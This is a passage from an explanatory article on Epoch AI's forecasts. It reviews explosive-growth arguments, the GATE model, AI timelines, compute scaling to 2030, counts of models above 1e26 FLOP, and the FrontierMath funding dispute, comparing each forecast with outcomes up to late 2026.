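Their main argument is that AI would remove a limit on growth. A company can invest in more machines, but society cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI systems could replace workers, investment would increase the labour force too, and the larger economy could then invest more in AI and research. In a standard growth model, this feedback makes growth accelerate if

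λ/φ + β > 1,

where β is the return to increasing all physical inputs, including AI workers, and λ/φ is the return to research. Using an estimate of 0.32 for research, Erdil and Besiroglu found that β only had to exceed 0.68. If doubling every input doubles output, β is 1.

They also considered an economy with no new technology. They estimated that hardware and electricity for an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices if AI matched the human brain's efficiency. At that price, growth would pass 30% a year if society saved about a fifth of its output, as many countries do. But the result depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does ten times as much computation, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to save everything it produced.

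Partial automation might be enough for a temporary boom. In one example, humans still do 10% of tasks, and those tasks moderately hold back the rest of the economy. Output still rises a hundredfold, because people move into the remaining tasks while AI does the others almost without limit. For growth to average 30% a year, that rise would have to happen within about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu considered the partial automation argument their weakest, partly because the world's computers at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

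They judged each of nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Among the more serious were:

- **Regulation.** Governments might restrict AI, but the economic and military rewards would make a lasting global ban hard to enforce. Britain's early bans on exporting industrial machinery did not stop the technology from spreading.
- **Slow automation.** Robotics and other physical work might take decades longer to automate than office work. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that the last tasks to be automated would add the most to output, because they would remove the final bottlenecks.
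- **Scarce inputs.** Land, energy or factories might run short. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, but factories are a harder problem. China's fastest growth was around 15% a year, only half the threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not" if AI could do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that there are even odds of automation and explosive growth both happening, but they argue only for the conditional claim.

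Many economists expect far less growth from AI. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil (2025) replied in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this was a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing language models, but that future AI would also do tasks current models cannot do at all.

That reply does not explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to imagine AI as able as top chief executives, together with robots that could do every task in autonomous factories. In this scenario, the median economist expected US growth of only about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. These economists disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about how quickly an economy can make use of very capable AI, so growth before such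 AI exists is weak evidence for either side.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts many of these ideas into a simulation. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute. This lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

Users choose how much training compute is needed to automate every task and how far below that level large-scale automation begins. Between those points, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same share of tasks. If the points are ten orders of magnitude apart, for example, each tenfold increase automates another tenth of the tasks that humans did at the start. Users can also change the limits on chip production and how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the economy.

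With its default settings, GATE projected world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI called extremely unlikely to be correct. The same settings implied that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output. When Epoch AI launched the model, it wrote that investment in AI computing might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time.

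Actual investment has grown quickly but is still far below 10% of world output. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and one estimate puts the 2026 figure at $755 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, and it would have to double about four more times to reach 10%.

Growth has changed far less than investment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in June 2026 that the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP, but the world economy still grows by about 3% a year. GATE's default figure for growth in 2027 is more than seven times that.

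Modest growth so far does not refute GATE or the explosive-growth argument, because AI has not replaced most labour. The shortfall in investment is a more direct problem for GATE's default settings. The model assumes a single planner who knows how automation will unfold and invests to maximise everyone's long-term consumption. Real investors don't know whether full automation is possible, and competitors may capture much of the benefit of their research. Epoch offered optional settings to account for both factors, but left them off by default.

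Other simplifications could make the forecast too high or too low. *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that workers who lose their jobs either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. It also leaves out any boost that AI gives to research in other fields, which could make growth faster. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praised how the model combined AI engineering with growth theory. The hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were much more sceptical of the 23% forecast. The model is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting growth in a given year.

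### Individual timelines

Epoch has no single forecast for when AI will match humans. Its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, publishes individual writers' views, and *AI in 2030* gives no date for general intelligence. The Direct Approach did not represent Barnett's personal view. In 2023, when Epoch published his essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he gave transformative AI about a 2% chance of arriving before 2030.

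In March 2025 Erdil estimated at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He reasoned that developers already had enough computing power to match a brain but lacked algorithms as good as the brain's. He guessed that finding them could take up to 1e45 FLOP of experiments, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Developers had already used perhaps 1e30, and he expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover three of the remaining fifteen orders of magnitude, a 20% chance, which he halved because the method might be wrong. He thought the true figure was significantly higher than 10%, since extra compute could make up for worse algorithms.

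The following month, Erdil argued that the most likely timelines were several decades long. He and Besiroglu also appeared on a podcast episode called "AGI is still 30 years away". Erdil had not necessarily changed his mind, because a 10% or 20% chance by 2030 is compatible with a much later median.

Also in April 2025, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. Everyone who wrote the Direct Approach or the explosive-growth paper had therefore left Epoch, so neither work is a good guide to what current staff believe.

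Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, were among those who stayed. In a podcast about the next 15 years, they argued that, on current trends, the default expectation for AI progress "should be wild". They also discussed what AI agents would be able to do in 2030 and what could happen with 100,000 self-improving robots.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects faster progress than Erdil did. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

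## Scaling to 2030: the forecasts and their first tests (2024–2026)

Most of Epoch's early work on compute extrapolated from past growth. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether the world could supply enough electricity, chips and data for that growth to continue. It concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The forecast covered technical feasibility and mostly left aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

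### What a run of 2e29 FLOP would need

For each possible bottleneck, Epoch estimated how much a single developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would give the same computing speed.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28–3e29 |
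| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. Its power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s and needed about 27 MW. A 2e29 FLOP run is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. All US data centres together used about 20 GW on average at the time.

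A developer could probably find that much power by linking several sites. Epoch projected that US data centres would have about 30 GW available for AI by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would control a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 GW. A third may be too high, since Epoch estimated in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

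Latency limits the size of a training run because a model learns in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can start. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model little. Larger models also take longer per step, so above some size a training run can't finish in a reasonable time, however many chips it uses. Epoch put that size well above 2e29 FLOP.

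*AI in 2030* (September 2025) forecast that, if current trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that is 5e29 FLOP, or 2.5 times the figure Epoch AI had called feasible a year earlier. The chips for such a run would cost about $200 billion.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Also in 2025, Epoch AI calculated when training runs would stop getting longer. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start allows a longer run, but on older chips and with older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to

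*T* × e^(−*gT*),

which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch assumed yearly gains of 3x from algorithms and 1.35x from hardware. That makes *g* = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

The length of frontier training runs had grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and, at that rate, would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster. The limit may have arrived sooner, because with Epoch's later estimate of 6x a year for algorithmic progress, the same formula gives a best run length of 5.7 months, which the trend would have reached in early 2026.

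Epoch researchers gave a second reason that year. Larger clusters take longer to plan and build, so developers have to commit money before they know whether the previous generation of models has paid off. The researchers expected this to slow investment gradually.

### Chips, power and money so far

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch forecast that the installed capacity of leading AI chips would grow 2.3x a year. That forecast has been too low so far. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, and Epoch estimates that it tripled in 2025.

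Additions have grown more slowly than the total stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth must slow towards it. Starting from a tripling in 2025, the stock would grow about 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, not far above the original forecast.

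Epoch expected training runs to grow faster than the supply of chips. They had room to do so, because the largest runs in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity while they were under way. If capacity grows 2.6x a year and runs don't get longer, 4x annual growth in training compute would raise that share to about a fifth in five years, and 5x growth would raise it to about two-thirds. The 2024 power estimate allowed a single run about a quarter of US AI capacity, so 4x a year looks possible until 2030 but 5x does not, unless chip production speeds up again.

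Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest known data centre, with about 1.1 GW of power and the computing speed of 700,000 H100s. Its power already exceeds the bottom of the 1–5 GW range forecast for a single campus in 2030.

Funding has not run short either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson) concluded, based partly on Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

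### The missing larger run

The largest known training run, still Grok 4, has not kept pace with these inputs. At 5x growth a year, it would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026. New Carlisle could complete a run of that size in about four months if its chips ran at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. The site may have come online too late for a model released by July, but physical limits no longer explain the gap well. Either developers have trained larger models without revealing their size, or they have used their chips for something else.

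Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 support the second explanation, at least for Anthropic. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were below 1e26 FLOP, that some of these advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media about outside estimates in general. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), summarised Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms had improved the models more than larger runs had, while experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) still needed a great deal of compute. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP.

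"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 1e26. Nesov had previously guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models took about 3e26, a good example of the overestimates Kaplan described. Nesov now expects about 1.5e27 for Anthropic's next large run, due to start in January 2027. That would still be below the 4e27 to 5.6e27 expected for that month if compute grows 4–5x a year from Grok 4.

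Slower growth in single runs is therefore the better explanation for Anthropic. This explanation is much less certain for OpenAI and Google, which have not made a similar statement. Policy may now add to the slowdown. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next frontier training run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Epoch had named changes in how society coordinates AI development as one of the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

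The forecasts for 2030 cannot be judged yet. If Grok 4 still holds the compute record in December 2026, compute would have to grow 4.4x a year from then to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, and 5.5x a year to reach the 5e29 FLOP implied by *AI in 2030*. The first rate is close to the historical trend, and the second is faster than Epoch's central estimate.

### Counting models above 1e26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The method projects the largest training run in each year, spreads other models below it according to the historical pattern, and counts how many pass the threshold. The median scenario assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6x a year.

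The count covers publicly known models and treats all versions built on one base model as a single entry, so frequent product updates don't raise it. The estimate of 30 looks too high and the conservative scenario looks closer, because the record has apparently stood since July 2025 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold. A precise grade may never be possible, since the count depends on Epoch's own estimates of undisclosed compute and will be too high if they are.

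Epoch concluded from this forecast that a fixed compute threshold would soon cover a large number of models, so governments would have to cope with that many models or raise the threshold. Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 1e26 FLOP to decide which models face extra safety duties. In late 2026, some of the most capable models fall below that threshold, the reverse of the problem Epoch expected. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

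### Capabilities and revenue

*AI in 2030* treated compute as the main driver of progress. Epoch assumed that once performance on a task improves with scale, it will usually keep improving, so it extended existing benchmark trends. It expected that by 2030 AI would, at a minimum, write complex scientific software from a description in plain language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into computer-checked proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols.

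In mathematics the minimum was far too low. Epoch gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which AI had shown little improvement, and did not extrapolate a date for it. Fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long and found with Claude. Alpöge had guided the approach, so this was not fully autonomous. But earlier that month, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run.

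Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, rose just as fast. The best score on Tier 4, the benchmark's most difficult level, was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

These results are consistent with a forecast of the least that AI would be able to do, but they make it a poor guide to what to expect. They also raise doubts about its reasoning, since capabilities advanced this far while the largest known training run stayed the same size. Epoch had called this a key uncertainty and warned that progress could be faster than forecast if compute was not the bottleneck.

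In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch warned that the rapid gains of reasoning models might soon slow. Developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training much faster than total training compute, but once it made up a large share of the total, it could grow no faster than the total did.

Overall progress did not slow. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The blogger nostalgebraist found in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the growth rate of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI and was still producing large gains after You's warning.

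The warning is still hard to grade because pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, also improved. Anthropic's loss on this task barely changed between mid-2024 and early 2025 but fell quickly in 2026. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a matching acceleration in ECI. This may be because reasoning training was adding less than before and better pretraining made up the difference.

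Revenue has been close to the forecast so far. Epoch expected the leading laboratories' revenue to keep growing about 3x a year and pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But the company's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November, so the trend may be weakening.

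### How outsiders use Epoch, and who pays for its work

Outsiders rely on Epoch's measurements more visibly than on its forecasts. Anthropic tracks its models with an internal version of the ECI. Its strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on this index in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan has proposed using such indices, along with other measures, to decide when developers should slow down. He preferred them to a limit on pretraining loss alone, which would miss the gains from reasoning training. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index.

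This trust makes Epoch's independence important. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, replied in January 2025 that a contract had prevented earlier disclosure, but that Epoch had made a mistake in not negotiating harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI.

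The dispute makes FrontierMath scores, including the 97.6% score, weaker evidence about OpenAI's models, but the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show the same progress without relying on Epoch's benchmark. The dispute does not directly affect the compute forecasts, which draw on other data.

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, and here Epoch disclosed the connection on the cover, with a statement that the conclusions were its own. A company investing heavily in AI has an interest in hearing that scaling can continue and will pay off. The results so far show no consistent bias in that direction. The compute forecast looks optimistic, but those for chip capacity and mathematics were too low.
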